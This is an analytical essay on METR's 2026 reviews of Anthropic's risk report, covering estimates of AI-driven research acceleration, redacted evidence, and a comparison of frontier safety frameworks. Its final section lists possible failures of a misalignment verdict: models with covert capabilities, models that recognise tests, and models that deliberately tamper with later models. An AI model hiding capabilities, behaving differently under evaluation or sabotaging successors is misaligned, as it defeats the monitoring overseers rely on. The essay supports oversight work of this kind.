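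In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR published a larger study of Anthropic's research on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures:

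| Measure | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same index with all developers' models | 1.4 times |

Only the part of the increase due to AI counts toward the threshold. METR guesses that this is about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. At 80%, if the overall pace has doubled, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old pace, which is below the threshold, but if it has tripled, AI alone has raised it to 2.6 times, which is well above. The threshold is reached when the overall pace is 2.25 times the old one, which is comfortably inside METR's range.

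METR's figures are for October, not July, so they can't show whether Anthropic was right in August. They do show that the threshold was too close, and the measurements too rough, for "not yet" to be very informative.

The answer also matters in practice because Anthropic plans to have certain protections ready by the time its models reach the threshold. They include much stronger security against the most capable attackers, fuller records of AI development inside the company, and internal red-teaming that finds more jailbreaks than the outside participants in its bug bounty programmes do. In August, Zvi judged that Anthropic was not close to having all of these protections and that they wouldn't be enough anyway. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models,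 not on what it had observed in current ones.

### What the reviewers could see and publish

METR reviewed the August report twice. The October reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, but for the November study METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

| | Misalignment (October) | Automated research (November) |
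|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal version of the Risk Report only | The private Risk Report, about 15 staff interviews, and internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or redact any of it | Redact non-public information |
| What it did | Removed nothing; METR made minor changes after comments | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

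Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions. But the internal report contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the reviewers could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This concern is reasonable, since publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous to publish.

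METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings relied on that evidence, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what it implies. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

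### Who accepts the risk, and by what rule

Anthropic uses its verdicts in applying its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since 2023 and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024, and both companies revised theirs in 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. All four leave the initial decision to the developer, and none sets a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

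| Framework | Who decides | What makes the remaining risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's leadership | A reasoned case about its absolute and marginal risk, set beside the benefits of its work |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body | A safety case showing that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level |
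| EU Code of Practice | The developer, under the eye of the EU's AI Office | The developer's own written criteria, with a safety margin |

OpenAI comes closest to defining the outcome. Its framework describes severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its threshold for deaths is hundreds of times lower than the Delphi study's one million, but its financial threshold is higher than the study's $100 billion. The framework doesn't specify how unlikely such harm must be for the safeguards to be sufficient.

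The EU code is the most demanding about procedure. Developers who sign it must define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and justify why the risk at a given tier is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that might fail. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or hold back the model. The code also requires independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But a developer with a high tolerance for risk can write lenient criteria, so the code's effect depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge those criteria.

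Anthropic's policy requires outside review only "in certain circumstances", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his analysis of the version introduced in February 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review of a risk report but had not requested one when the August report came out. Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, complained that the new version abandoned Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

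Flexibility weakens a threshold, which restrains a company only if the company can't easily change it. Since its February report, Anthropic has reworded its thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons. The weapons threshold now concerns only whether AI can substitute for scarce human experts. Zvi considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about the routes it omits. More generally, he expects any leading AI company to rewrite a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, and to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it hasn't crossed one. If he is right, the company's judgment at the time matters more than its written policy, which thresholds were meant to prevent.

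Other developers' frameworks are no more definite. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every framework would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had set no quantitative risk tolerance, and most had not specified the capabilities that would make them pause development. Anthropic's new policy, which came after the scoring, doesn't contain a numerical tolerance either.

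A numerical limit on acceptable risk wouldn't be enough by itself. If a company said it would accept a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and then estimated its own risk as "low", nobody could tell whether the risk was within that limit.

### Seven questions for reading a verdict

The same questions can be put to any company's claim that the risk from its model is acceptable. These are the answers for Anthropic's verdict on misalignment:

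| Question | Anthropic's misalignment verdict, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| What outcome does it cover? | Deliberate tampering by a model that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It leaves out honest mistakes. |
| Over what period? | It covers the models of 15 July 2026, including any harm they do by corrupting later models. "Low" isn't a rate per year. |
| Compared with what baseline? | None for the main rating, which is absolute. Anthropic discusses its marginal risk separately. |
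| Which safeguards does it count? | Monitoring, isolated test environments, checks on code, and security for model weights. |
| What is the evidence for each? | Tests of the monitoring and experience with earlier models. The isolation of test environments had recently failed. |
| Who checked it? | METR, from the internal report alone. It agreed with the rating but found the argument inadequate. |
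| What would reverse it? | Anthropic lists four ways it could be wrong, but no test result that would change the rating. |

The four possible errors are that models have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, that their abilities or inclinations change suddenly as they grow, that they recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment is more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects. All four are plausible, and a reader could watch for evidence of any of them, but Anthropic has not committed to a response.

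The company could set a threshold for misalignment, as it does for automated research, where it names a CoBench score that would indicate a model able to replace its researchers. The misalignment threshold could be a score on its tests of covert ability above which it would no longer treat an absence of suspicious behaviour as evidence of safety. A model that passed that score would undermine most of the eight claims at once, so the company would need to revise the rating immediately, but its policy provides for a new risk report only every three to six months.
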